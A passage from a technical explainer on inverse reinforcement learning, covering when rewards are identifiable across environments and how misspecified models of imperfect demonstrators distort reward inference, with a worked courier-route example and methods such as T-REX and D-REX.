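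Cao and colleagues proved that two noisily rational demonstrators who share a reward reveal it up to a constant if their dynamics or discount factors differ in the right way. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) expresses this condition in terms of shaping. Identification fails if shaping the true reward with one potential in the first environment and another in the second can produce the same new reward.

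Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a test that a designer can run before collecting any demonstrations. For $n$ states and $k$ actions, the reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if

$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I - \gamma_1 P^1_{a_1} & I - \gamma_2 P^2_{a_1} \\ \vdots & \vdots \\ I - \gamma_1 P^1_{a_k} & I - \gamma_2 P^2_{a_k} \end{pmatrix} = 2n - 1$$

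where $P^i_a$ is the table of transition probabilities for action $a$ in environment $i$. The matrix has $2n$ columns because each demonstrator has $n$ unknown long-run values. The rank counts how many of these unknowns the two policies determine together, and the one left over is the constant.

Rolland and colleagues proved that no number of environments is enough to fully identify the reward if the state includes something, such as the weather, that changes independently of the actions and of everything else. The user might enjoy rainy deliveries or hate them, but either preference leads to the same routes because the courier can't influence the rain. The ambiguity does no harm until the courier can wait for the rain to stop, when the right choice depends on which preference the user has.

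Often a designer doesn't need to identify the whole reward. To choose between D and E, the courier only has to know whether $a$ is below 0.4. Rolland and colleagues also found conditions under which any reward that fits two demonstrators leads to the best policy in a given third environment. They showed that identifying the full reward is easier if the designer can limit it to a few known features.

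### How different the environments must be

The rank test is pass or fail, and a pass can be misleading when data is limited. Suppose the courier has watched the user choose between A and B, and can now watch a choice between A and a new route that saves 3 minutes but crosses 2.1 metres of flower bed. The second choice gives the equation 2.1$b$ − 3$a$ = 0.45. Together with 2$b$ − 3$a$ = 0.4, this gives the careful user's true weights, $a$ = 0.2 and $b$ = 0.5, as the only solution. But if the learner estimates the 0.45 as 0.50, the solution becomes $a$ = 0.53 and $b$ = 1.0, and the courier takes E. An error of this size would be typical even after 1,700 choices.

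The same error in the equation for B and C hardly matters. It gives $a$ = 0.21 and $b$ = 0.52, and the courier still takes D. Each equation is a line on a graph of $a$ against $b$, and the point where two lines cross gives the values of $a$ and $b$. The lines for A and B and for B and C cross at 30 degrees. Those in the first example cross at 1.3 degrees, so a slight shift in one of them moves their crossing point a long way.

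*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows the same problem in tasks with many steps. In its example, the demonstrator wants to be in one of two states. Actions have no effect on the state in the first environment, and one action has a tiny effect in the second. This pair of environments passes the rank test, yet the exact opposite of the true reward fits the demonstrations in both almost perfectly. A policy trained on this reversed reward performs badly in a third environment where actions do control the state.

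They measure the difference between two environments by the angles between their sets of possible shaping terms. The smallest of these **principal angles** is always zero, because both sets contain the constants. The second, $\theta_2$, determines how well the reward transfers. If the inferred reward makes each demonstrator's regret at most $\hat\varepsilon$, then the policy trained on it has a true regret in any environment of at most

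$$\varepsilon = \frac{\hat\varepsilon}{\eta\,\sigma\,\sin^2(\theta_2/2)}$$

where η and σ depend on the task and on how random the demonstrators are. Reducing the angle from 60 degrees to 6 makes the bound about 90 times larger.

Demonstrations from one environment can be enough if the new one is similar. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved a second bound for this case, which depends on the *largest* principal angle between the two environments. Even with a perfect fit, this bound grows as the environments become less alike.

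Neither bound is useful as a numerical guarantee. With γ = 0.9, four actions, rewards up to 1 and a temperature of 1, two factors in the first bound alone multiply to about 8 × 10¹⁵. That bound also gets looser as the demonstrator becomes less random, because someone who nearly always takes the best option reveals little about how much worse the others are. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour note that both bounds describe the worst case. In their test on a grid where wind pushed two demonstrators in different directions, stronger wind increased the second angle and improved transfer, as the theory predicts.

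### Choosing where to watch

If environments are easy to change but demonstrations are hard to obtain, the learner should choose the environments in which to request demonstrations. A robotics laboratory can alter the weight of an object in seconds, but each demonstration takes a skilled operator. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proved that a learner that can choose any environment in which to observe behaviour can identify a reward over $d$ states to within ε using a number of environments that grows only as log($d$/ε).

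In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) study the more realistic case in which the learner has a fixed list of environments. They propose a two-phase method, assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the demonstrator is noisily rational with a known temperature.

1. Request demonstrations in each environment in turn until the estimated weights are reasonably reliable.
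2. Then repeatedly choose the environment that is expected to reveal most about the directions in which the weights are still uncertain, and update the estimate.

If the learner has watched only A and B, it is most uncertain in the direction where $a$ and $b$ rise together in the ratio 2 to 3. The method would then choose B and C over the route with 2.1 metres of flower bed.

After $n$ rounds with $m$ demonstrations each, the regret in an environment $P$, which need not be on the list, is

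$$\tilde{\mathcal{O}}\left(\frac{d_\star\, d_U}{nm}\right) + \mathcal{O}\big(g_\perp(P)\, B_\theta^2\big)$$

ignoring constants and logarithms. In the first term, $d_U$ is the number of independent directions in the weights that the listed environments can reveal between them, and $d_\star$ adjusts this number for noise in the demonstrations. This term shrinks as demonstrations accumulate, and doesn't depend on how many environments are on the list. In the second term, $g_\perp(P)$ measures how strongly behaviour in $P$ depends on directions that none of the listed environments reveal, and $B_\theta$ is the largest size the weights could have. No number of demonstrations reduces this term. The designer can reduce it only by adding different environments to the list.

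Villin and colleagues first tested the method on random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. The learner could choose from 10 environments and received 100 demonstrations. The table shows the learner's worst regret, multiplied by 100, over 1,000 environments it had never seen. The 10 environments differed from each other by similar amounts in one version of the test, while in the other some were much more alike than others.

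| Method | Similar differences | Uneven differences |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice after a first phase | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward inferred from one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behavioural cloning in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| Robust imitation across several environments | 4.91 | 24.47 |

Active choice helped most when the differences were uneven, because taking turns among the environments wastes demonstrations on near-duplicates. Skipping the first phase gave the best results, but the guarantee doesn't cover that version.

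The table also bears on the older question of whether inferring a reward is worth the trouble compared with copying. With demonstrations from only one environment, behavioural cloning did better than inferring a reward in both tests. In a separate test where all the listed environments revealed the same information about the reward, copying did as well as every other method. The advantage of inferring a reward in these tests came from combining evidence across environments. But the reward here had a separate weight for every state and action, so a learner with a few well-chosen features might do better from one environment.

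The second set of tests used 100 random mazes, each with three goals of unknown value. Active choice without the first phase did as well with 20 demonstrations as taking turns did with 100. The two-phase method caught up with active choice alone after about 60 demonstrations. The learner often chose mazes in which walls blocked all the goals. A noisily rational demonstrator in such a maze wanders at random, which shows that all the ordinary squares have the same reward. A real person would be more likely to stop, or to search for a gap in the wall, and the learner would then draw the wrong conclusion.

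### Estimating both environments together

The usual procedure infers a reward in the old environment, then treats it as fixed while planning in the new one. Any error in the inferred reward therefore carries directly into the plan. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) instead solves the equations for both environments at once. The method needs demonstrations from the old environment and records of what each action led to in the new one, but no rewards.

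The long-run values in each environment must satisfy an equation linking each state to the next, and an imperfect fit leaves an error in that equation. Hao and colleagues proved that in the two-step procedure, a small error in the old environment's equation changes the new environment's values in direct proportion. In the joint procedure, this proportional effect cancels, leaving only much smaller terms. Errors from misjudging the old environment's dynamics remain, and the designer still has to settle the ambiguity in the reward with a normalisation, as in GenPQR.

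They tested both procedures on a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 patient states and 8 treatment combinations, where the new environment had different transition probabilities from the old one. With 2,500 recorded episodes from the old environment and 25,000 from the new one, joint estimation cut the mean squared error in state values from 83.4 to 6.7. But regret fell only from 0.171 to 0.168, because the two-step procedure had already found nearly the same policy. Its main mistake was in estimating how well that policy would do. Joint estimation is therefore most useful when somebody has to decide whether a policy is good enough to use.

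### When there is only one environment

Sometimes a second environment isn't available, and the learner has to choose a policy for the new setting from the feasible set alone. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) divides existing methods into three groups. Most pick an arbitrary reward from the set. Some choose the policy with the smallest worst-case regret. Others minimise the average regret, which is the same as planning with the average reward, because a policy's expected return is linear in the reward.

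The last two approaches depend on how far the set extends. Suppose the courier has seen only A and B and considers values of $a$ from 0 to 1 equally likely. The average weights are $a$ = 0.5 and $b$ = 0.95, which favour E. Minimising the worst-case loss also leads to E, which loses at most 0.6, while D could lose 0.9. If the courier considers only values of $a$ up to 0.6, both approaches lead to D. The user's behaviour is the same in both cases, so the route changes only because the designer chose a different limit.

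Lazzati and Metelli show that a seemingly neutral limit, such as allowing every reward between −1 and 1, makes some policies more probable than others before the learner has seen any behaviour. They therefore define a range of rewards that makes all policies equally probable in the original environment, and take the centre, or **centroid**, of the part that fits the demonstrations. For a demonstrator who always takes the best option, the centroid gives a reward of 1 to each demonstrated action and 0 to the alternatives in the same state. For a noisily rational demonstrator, it is log π, up to scale and a constant.

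Like the reward from AIRL's simplest discriminator, log π contains no information beyond the policy. In Lazzati and Metelli's simulations, a demonstrator moved around a grid, and the new environment reversed the effect of every arrow key. Planning with the centroid mostly repeated the demonstrator's key presses, so if the demonstrator had been heading for a place on the right, the new policy would move away from it. The centroid avoids favouring one explanation over another, but inferring the destination requires favouring some explanations.

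### Choosing environments and testing for dependence on them

When a reward's features are known, a designer can work out beforehand what each choice would reveal. Each comparison between two options gives one equation, as with 2$b$ − 3$a$ for A and B. The designer needs at least as many independent equations as weights, and should prefer comparisons whose lines cross at large angles. The rank test and the principal angles do the same job for longer tasks, but both require a good estimate of the dynamics.

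It helps if the same action leads to different places in different environments, since shaping can go undetected wherever an action always has the same result. The environments should also include the trade-offs that will matter after deployment. Demonstrations from a hundred neighbourhoods would tell us nothing about $b$ if none of them had a flower bed. The demonstrator must also want the same thing in every environment. If the user is careful at home but hurried near the office, a single set of weights fitted to both will describe neither.

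Several checks can show that a reward depends on its training environment. A designer can fit the reward on all but one environment and test whether it predicts the user's choices in the one left out. The reward from the square and the park would fail this test if the road layout changed. The designer can also look at where the reward is high. If it is high all along the demonstrated path, and not just at the destination, it may include the long-run values, as in AIRL's blocked maze. A third check is to change what the actions do, train a policy on the reward, and see whether the policy repeats the old actions regardless of where they lead.

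Refitting the reward from several random starting points also helps, but it is better to compare the decisions the fitted rewards lead to in the new environment than their numerical values. Rewards that differ only by a constant or by shaping can have very different values. The designer can also search the feasible set for the reward that most favours each option in the new environment. With evidence from only A and B, this search would find both (0, 0.2), which favours D, and (1, 1.7), which favours E. The courier should then ask its user to choose between B and C before making a delivery in the new neighbourhood.

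## What goes wrong when the demonstrator is imperfect

So far, the courier's user has usually known every route and made mistakes only at random, with serious mistakes rarer than minor ones. Real people also overlook options, misjudge consequences, give in to impatience and attempt things they can't do. These faults affect a learner in different ways, and the noisily rational model handles only one of them properly.

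| Fault | Courier example | What a noisily rational learner makes of it |
|---|---|---|
| Random slips | The user sometimes presses the wrong button | Noise |
| Ignorance | The user has never heard of route B | Dislike of B |
| Systematic bias | The user is too impatient to think about the flowers | Less concern for flowers |
| Limited skill | The user can't steer through a narrow gate on B | Dislike of B |

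The model handles random slips fairly well, even when they don't fit its formula. Suppose the careful user presses a random button one time in ten, so that some slips are as likely to be serious as minor. With unlimited data, the learner infers $a$ = 0.14 and $b$ = 0.39 instead of 0.2 and 0.5. Both weights shrink, much as they would if the user's temperature were higher, but their ratio rises only from 2.5 to 2.8. The courier still takes D in the new neighbourhood.

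A bias can change the ratio much more. Suppose an impatient user counts only half the damage to the flowers when choosing a route, and regrets the other half later. This user chooses as if $b$ were 0.25, so the learner infers 0.25. In the new neighbourhood it values D at −2.4 and E at −1.95, so it drives through the flowers. Adjusting the temperature can't help, because that rescales both weights by the same factor.

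Limited skill can look like either of these. A user whose hand is unsteady everywhere seems noisier, while a user who can't get through the gate on B behaves like someone who dislikes B or doesn't know about it.

### A route the user doesn't know

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who notices only the more expensive of two packs of peanuts, because its packaging is flashy. A robot that thinks the shopper compared both packs will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging and high prices.

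In the courier example, the same mistake can reverse the sign of both weights. A careful user who doesn't know about route B chooses between A and C, and in 1,000 deliveries takes A 881 times and C 119 times. Suppose the learner assumes that the user knew about B and rejected it every time. To match the ratio of A to C, the weights must satisfy

$$6b - 5a = \log\frac{881}{119} = 2.0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad b = \frac{2 + 5a}{6}$$

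The log odds of B against A are then

$$3a - 2b = \frac{4a - 2}{3}$$

The user never takes B in the learner's data, so the fit improves as these odds fall, and reducing $a$ always lowers them. Once $a$ falls below −0.4, $b$ is negative too. The last column of the table shows the average log-probability of a delivery, which is higher for a better fit.

| $a$ | $b$ | Predicted A | Predicted B | Predicted C | Fit |
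|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (true) | 0.5 (true) | 0.554 | 0.371 | 0.075 | −0.83 |
| −1 | −0.5 | 0.787 | 0.107 | 0.107 | −0.48 |
| −4 | −3 | 0.879 | 0.002 | 0.119 | −0.37 |

The true weights fit worst, and the learner infers that the user enjoys long drives and trampled flowers. No sensible weights could fit much better. Taking A 40% of the time and C 60% would average 7 minutes and 3.6 metres of flower bed. B also takes 7 minutes but crosses only 2 metres, so anyone who minds crossing flowers must prefer B to at least one of the others. If the designer forbids negative weights, the best fit is $a$ = 0 and $b$ = 0.51, which would mean that the user doesn't care about time at all.

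The error might not show up straight away. With $a$ = −4 and $b$ = −3, the courier still takes A in the old neighbourhood and D in the new one, as the user would want. But if someone opens a 20-minute route across 8 metres of flower bed, the courier will choose it over D, although its penalty for the careful user is 8.0, compared with 2.4 for D.

A wrong list of options isn't always this harmful. Freedman and colleagues proved that such errors cancel out on average if the person would make the same choice from either list and the learner is as likely to assume too few options as too many. The courier's learner meets neither condition, because the user would often have taken B if they had known about it, and the learner always adds an option. In their simulated grids, the median loss was zero for every kind of error they tested. The worst losses came when the learner wrongly assumed that the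 person had the best option and also overlooked options that the person did have.

### Why behaviour can't separate goals from biases

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that a learner can't determine both a user's reward and the user's faults from behaviour alone. They describe a person as a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns the reward into a policy and includes all the person's biases. The learner observes only the resulting policy, $\pi = p(R)$.

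For any reward, some planner produces the observed policy, so the behaviour rules out no reward at all. Suppose the user always takes route A. Three extreme explanations fit perfectly:

- The user is a perfect maximiser, and the reward is 1 for taking A and 0 for anything else.
- The user is a perfect minimiser, and the reward is −1 for taking A and 0 for anything else.
- The user is indifferent to everything, and takes A whatever the reward is.

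The impatient user's choices are ambiguous in the same way, but less severely. A user with $b$ = 0.5 who ignores half the damage makes exactly the same choices as a patient user with $b$ = 0.25.

Several rewards can also fit the behaviour of a demonstrator who follows the assumed model, but watching the demonstrator in a second environment can often show which is right. That may not help here, because the three explanations can be extended to every new environment. Armstrong and Mindermann also show that, for any policy an assistant follows, some reward consistent with the demonstrator's behaviour gives the assistant at least half the largest possible regret.

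The usual way to choose between explanations that fit equally well is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't help when each explanation pairs a reward function with a planner, the procedure that turns the reward function into behavior. They measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes it.

1. Any program that describes the true planner and reward can be extended to compute the policy. A few more lines turn the policy into one of the extreme explanations. These explanations are therefore at most slightly longer than the simplest one that fits.
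2. Reversing the sign of the reward and making the planner minimise instead of maximise leaves the policy unchanged. This adds almost nothing to the program, so simplicity can't distinguish a reward from its opposite.
3. The true explanation is probably much longer than the extreme ones, because it has to specify human biases in detail, such as why an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

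They prove the first two steps for programming languages in which these operations are short, but the third is only a conjecture. The third step matters because a preference for simplicity usually halves an explanation's probability for every extra bit of length. If the extreme explanations were 20 bits longer than the true one, the learner would still favour the true one by a factor of about a million. The second step is harder to avoid, since two minus signs add very little length in any ordinary programming language.

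### Assuming something about people

Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that inferring goals is hopeless. People often agree about each other's wishes and weaknesses, so they must share assumptions that don't come from observation alone. A learner could start from similar assumptions.

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built a learner that allows for false beliefs and impatience. It models impatience as hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of something $d$ steps away by $1 + kd$. Suppose $k = 1$, a doughnut worth 6 is three steps away, and a vegetarian meal worth 10 is two steps further along the same street. At the start, the doughnut is worth 6/4 = 1.5 and the meal 10/6 = 1.67, so the person sets out for the meal. At the doughnut shop's door, the doughnut is worth 6 and the meal only 10/3 = 3.33, so the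 person buys the doughnut instead. Ordinary exponential discounting can't produce this reversal, because each step closer raises both values by the same factor.

The learner allows for both people who foresee such temptations and people who don't. In the main example, someone chose the doughnut shop on two trips, and on a third took a long way round to the vegetarian café to avoid passing the doughnut shop's door. A learner that ignored impatience would infer a preference for doughnuts, because the person chose them more often. Evans and colleagues' learner put the probability that the person preferred the café at 0.59. Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54% agreed, which is barely distinguishable from an even split given the margin of error of 7 percentage points. The participants were judging an invented person, so the experiment shows that the model's inferences roughly match people's,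 but not that either are right about anybody's real wishes.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried the weaker assumption that the demonstrator is close to optimal in some unspecified way. They represented the planner with a neural network, trained it to imitate a perfect planner, and then adjusted the network and the inferred rewards together to fit the demonstrations. On simulated grids, policies based on the inferred rewards earned 86.4% of the maximum reward, averaged over 12 kinds of demonstrator. Without the initial training, they earned 2.6%. This is roughly what we would expect from the impossibility argument, since the learner then had no information about whether the demonstrator was seeking rewards or avoiding them.

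### Adding evidence from known rewards

If a learner is given people's goals along with their behaviour, it can learn how they plan and use that to infer goals it isn't given. In a second test, Shah and colleagues gave the network 7,000 policies with their true rewards, then had it infer the rewards behind another 1,000. The table compares this approach with assuming a fixed model of the demonstrator. The last column replaces the network with an exact planning calculation, which assumes near-optimal behaviour. Figures are percentages of the maximum reward.

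| Simulated demonstrator | Network, assumes optimal | Network, assumes noisily rational | Network, learns the planner | Exact planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 87.3 | 73.9 | 86.9 | 98.1 |
| Impatient | 86.4 | 74.4 | 91.1 | 96.1 |
| Noisy | 8.5 | 90.7 | 91.4 | 8.7 |
| Noisy and impatient | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 | 47.7 |
| Average over all 12 | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 71.9 |

Learning the planner gave the best average result. But when the demonstrator made no random slips, the exact planner did better, even if the demonstrator had a bias that the planner didn't account for. Shah and colleagues therefore concluded that the network's inaccuracy hurt performance more than learning the bias helped. Their table supports this conclusion only for demonstrators without slips, because the exact planner did very badly with most of those who made them.

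The test also made it easy to learn from biased demonstrators, because a policy could earn nearly the maximum reward by going to the best square and staying there. The learner only had to work out which square that was, and an impatient demonstrator who eventually gets there reveals it almost as well as a perfect one.

Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, leave out the planner and train a network to infer rewards directly from behaviour, using examples where the rewards are known. The network came close to the best possible performance on Shah and colleagues' benchmark. The demonstrator can be bad at the task in any way, provided that the training examples came from people who are bad at it in the same way.

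Both methods need the true rewards behind some human behaviour, and these are hard to get. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) point out in *Human irrationality* that experimenters who want to collect them must first work out what their participants want, and may make the same mistakes they are trying to study. A researcher can instead assign a goal, for example by paying participants for points in a game, but people may plan differently when playing for points than when shopping for dinner.

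*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) studies single yes-or-no decisions made under uncertainty, where the person has to balance two kinds of mistake. A doctor, for instance, might treat a healthy patient or send a sick one home. The paper gives conditions under which a learner can identify exactly how the person weighs the two mistakes, even if the person decides imperfectly, and shows that this is easier when the decisions are more uncertain.

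### Knowing roughly what the bias is

A learner may not need an exact description of the person's faults. Chan and colleagues simulated biased people, creating each bias by changing one part of the equation for optimal planning. Some of the simulated people overestimated their chances of success, some felt losses more keenly than gains, and some looked only a few steps ahead. Chan and colleagues then measured how much probability a Bayesian learner gave to the true reward.

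A learner that wrongly assumed noisy rationality could do worse than one that ignored the behaviour and kept its prior. In one grid, a short-sighted person went to a small reward nearby because they couldn't see a larger one further off. The learner concluded that the two rewards were about equally good. When the learner knew the type of bias but not its strength, it often did much better than when it assumed noisy rationality. Even a learner that assumed the wrong kind of short-sightedness did better than one that ignored short-sightedness altogether.

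A biased person can be more informative than a rational one if the learner models the bias correctly. Chan and colleagues showed this by simulating drivers who merged into traffic and differed in how much they cared about speed. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead all merged in much the same way. Among those who planned only three or five steps ahead, the ones who cared most about speed left the road to overtake, so their behaviour revealed their preference. The table gives the log loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the learner gave to the true reward. With four possible rewards, guessing would give 1.386.

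| Steps the driver plans ahead | Log loss (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 |
| 5 | 0.824 |
| 7 | 1.383 |

A log loss of 0.690 corresponds to a typical probability of 50% for the true reward, while 1.383 corresponds to 25%, no better than guessing. Chan and colleagues also tested biases on small random environments. They found that, given enough data, every bias except the one based on how people perceive gains and losses was more informative than perfect rationality at some strength.

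These results need a precise model of the bias, which nobody has for real people. An approximate model still did better than the noisily rational assumption, but Chan and colleagues say that exploiting the extra information requires a more accurate one. They suggest that people could be trained to demonstrate short-sightedly on purpose, though for driving, at least, this seems unsafe outside a simulator.

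### Which modelling errors are harmless

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate (2022) studied how far a real demonstrator can depart from the learner's assumed model before the inferred reward goes wrong, even with unlimited data. They considered a weaker standard, which requires the inferred reward to have the same best policies as the true reward, and a stronger one, which requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

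They treat maximum causal entropy separately from the simpler version of the noisily rational model, in which the person judges each action by the best return available after it.

| Assumed model | Errors that leave the best policies right | Errors that leave the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| Always optimal | None | None; the ranking can be wrong even without an error |
| Noisily rational | Any, if the demonstrator takes the best action most often in every state | A wrong temperature only |
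| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | A wrong temperature only |

The weaker standard is fairly easy to meet with the noisily rational model. The user who has never heard of route B meets the condition, because A is the best route and this user takes it most often. The learner therefore identifies the best route in the old neighbourhood, even though its conclusions about flowers are wrong. The impatient user fails the condition, taking B 41% of the time and A only 37%. Neither standard covers a move to a new neighbourhood.

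The temperature can be wrong by any amount without affecting the ranking. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that, under maximum causal entropy, the error may even depend on the true reward. But none of the models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics under either standard, except in trivial cases. This is a problem because designers often choose the discount factor for convenience, and estimates of how people discount the future vary widely.

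### How large the errors can get

A reward can fail both of these standards and still be nearly right. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) showed that a slightly wrong discount factor won't necessarily do only slight damage, although they had presumed so in 2022. They treat each reward function as an arrow, remove the parts that never affect the ranking of policies (such as potential shaping), and scale what is left to a length of 1. The distance between two rewards is half the gap between the tips of their arrows, so it is 0 when the rankings are identical and 1 when the rewards are exact opposites. A distance of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees between the arrows.

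No matter how close the assumed discount factor is to the true one, the distance cannot be guaranteed to be below 0.5. In the earlier example, the courier reaches the customer through the square or the park, and turning right, through the park, is better by 0.5. The learner assumes γ = 0.9, so its reward may include any shaping that cancels at 0.9. For example, the shaping might subtract 90 for entering the square and add 100 for leaving it a step later. If the user's true discount factor is 0.91, a courier that plans with the true factor values the 100 at 91, so the route through the square gains 1 and now looks better.

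A small error in the learner's model of the dynamics can do the same. Suppose a swing bridge is open 51% of the time, but the learner's model uses 50%. Adding 100 to the reward for finding the bridge open and subtracting 100 from the reward for finding it closed leaves its expected value unchanged at 50%, but raises it by 2 at 51%.

Both examples need rewards with very large parts that almost cancel, which few designers would accept. A reward with two weights, one on minutes and one on metres, cannot contain such parts. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible rewards might avoid the problem, but only if the restricted set still includes the true reward.

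Their broadest theorem concerns errors in the policy itself. If the demonstrator's policy can differ even slightly from the modelled one, no continuous model, including both noisily rational ones, can guarantee any distance below 1. This is because some people are almost indifferent. A user with $a$ = 0.002 and $b$ = 0.005 and a user with the opposite weights take each route about a third of the time, and their probabilities differ by at most 0.8 percentage points. A tiny error could make the learner mistake one for the other and reverse the ranking. But neither user would lose more than 0.02 per delivery, because they hardly care which route the courier takes. The distance doesn't measure how strongly people feel, so this mistake counts as much as reversing the wishes of someone who loves flowers.

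Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reached a more encouraging result in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They identified assumptions under which the error in the inferred reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model of the person, and checked their theory on control tasks with simulated and human data. The courier's three-route problem behaves this way. If 10 of 1,000 deliveries move from B to A, the estimate of $a$ falls from 0.20 to 0.17 and that of $b$ from 0.50 to 0.48.

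According to Schwarzer and colleagues, Hong and colleagues also showed that in tasks with continuous actions, arbitrarily small errors in the model can cause almost arbitrarily large errors in the reward. Skalse and Abate object that the encouraging result assumes that exactly one reward fits the data best, which is rarely true. The result also requires the likelihood to have a single, sharply curved peak. With only routes A and B, the courier's likelihood is flat along a whole line of weights, so it has no such peak. Skalse and Abate add that Hong and colleagues measure error by the numerical difference between rewards, which is a poor guide to whether those rewards rank policies alike.

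### A wrongly assumed temperature

Even a wrong temperature has a cost in some uses. Villin and colleagues, who proposed choosing environments actively, extended their analysis to a demonstrator whose temperature $T_E$ differs from the assumed temperature $T$. To the learner, this looks like rewards scaled by the factor $T/T_E$. If the mismatch is small enough, the demonstrator's own loss, judged by the true reward and the assumed temperature, is at most

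$$\left(\frac{T}{T_E} - 1\right)^2 \max_P \lVert\theta\rVert^2_{\mathcal{H}_P}$$

where θ holds the reward weights, and the second factor measures how sensitive behaviour in environment $P$ is to the size of the rewards. For a single decision at temperature 1, this factor is just the variance of the reward under the user's choices. For the careful user's three routes it is 0.27. If the learner's scale is wrong by 10%, the loss is at most 0.003, and if it is wrong by 20%, at most 0.011, about four times as much.

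The policy trained on the inferred reward has the same loss, up to a constant factor, and more demonstrations don't reduce it. This is consistent with Skalse and Abate's finding that a wrong temperature leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, because Villin and colleagues train policies that are deliberately a little random, and a reward on the wrong scale makes them too random or not random enough. A courier that always takes the route with the highest inferred reward would avoid this loss.

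## Methods that learn from imperfect demonstrators

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone isn't enough to determine both what people want and how they go wrong. Methods that learn from imperfect demonstrators therefore rely on other information about the demonstrators.

| What the learner knows | What it does | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Which runs are better than others | Fits a reward that puts the runs in that order | The order is wrong in a consistent way, or says too little about what a good run would look like |
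| Who produced each run | Estimates each person's skill and relies more on the skilled | Everyone has the same fault, or similar skill |
| The true rewards behind some earlier behaviour | Learns to translate behaviour into rewards | New people go wrong in new ways |
| A limit on how far each person falls short | Discards every reward under which someone exceeds their limit | A limit is too strict |

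### Knowing the order

Score-based IRL can use poor runs if someone scores each one. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, introduced a method that needs only a ranking. Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation (T-REX) trains a neural network to give each state a reward. If $R(\tau)$ is the sum of these rewards along a run τ, training minimises

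$$L = \sum_{(i,j)} \log\Big(1 + e^{R(\tau_i) - R(\tau_j)}\Big)$$

where the sum covers every pair in which $\tau_j$ ranks above $\tau_i$. Each term is the negative logarithm of the probability that a noisily rational person at temperature 1 would choose the higher-ranked run.

Ordinary IRL fits a reward that makes the demonstrations nearly optimal. T-REX fits a reward only to the ranking of the demonstrations, so that reward can score other behavior higher than any of them. Suppose the courier has recordings of routes B and C but not A, and the user ranks B above C. The advantage of B is 4$b$ − 2$a$, and a fit that starts from zero weights increases it by raising $b$ and lowering $a$. The resulting reward ranks A highest, although nobody demonstrated it. This ranking is right for the careful user, but the user with $a$ = 0.3 and $b$ = 0.3 also ranks B above C and prefers B to A, so the extrapolation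 is wrong for that user.

Twelve demonstrations form only 66 pairs, so Brown and colleagues trained on thousands of pairs of short excerpts, assuming that an excerpt from a better demonstration is usually better than an excerpt from a worse one.

A second method, Disturbance-based Reward Extrapolation (D-REX), makes its own ranking (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019, *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*).

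1. Copy the demonstrations with behavioural cloning.
2. Run the copy with several amounts of noise. In the Atari tests, it acted at random 2%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the time.
3. Rank the runs with less noise above those with more, and apply T-REX.

D-REX assumes that the demonstrations are better than random behaviour and that noise makes them worse. It can correct random slips, but not necessarily a consistent mistake. If the program compares the careful user's choices with completely random ones, the best fit is $a$ = 0.2 and $b$ = 0.5, the true weights. A courier that always takes the best route under these weights gets −2.0 per delivery, while the user averages −2.3. But if the demonstrator always takes B, even though A is better, the noisy copies will sometimes take A, and the program will rank those deliveries below the demonstrator's. Any reward that fits this ranking makes B the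 best route.

For rewards that are weighted sums of features, with weights whose sizes add up to at most 1, the D-REX paper proves that the new policy will outperform the demonstrations on average if

$$J^* - J_D > \Delta + \frac{2e}{1-\gamma}$$

Here $J^*$ is the best possible return, $J_D$ is the average return of the demonstrations, and $e$ is the largest error in the inferred reward of any state. Δ is the largest difference between the new policy and the best policy in the discounted total of any feature. At γ = 0.9, an error of 0.01 means that the demonstrations must fall short of the best possible return by more than 0.2, so a bad demonstrator is easier to beat than a good one. Checking the condition requires knowing the true reward.

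Both methods stood out in 2019 because adversarial imitation learned almost nothing on Atari games. The table compares each new policy's average score with that of the best demonstration it learned from. The demonstrators were partly trained game-playing programs, and T-REX received a perfect ranking of the demonstrations, based on their true scores.

| Game | Best demonstration for T-REX | T-REX | Best demonstration for D-REX | D-REX |
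|---|---|---|---|---|
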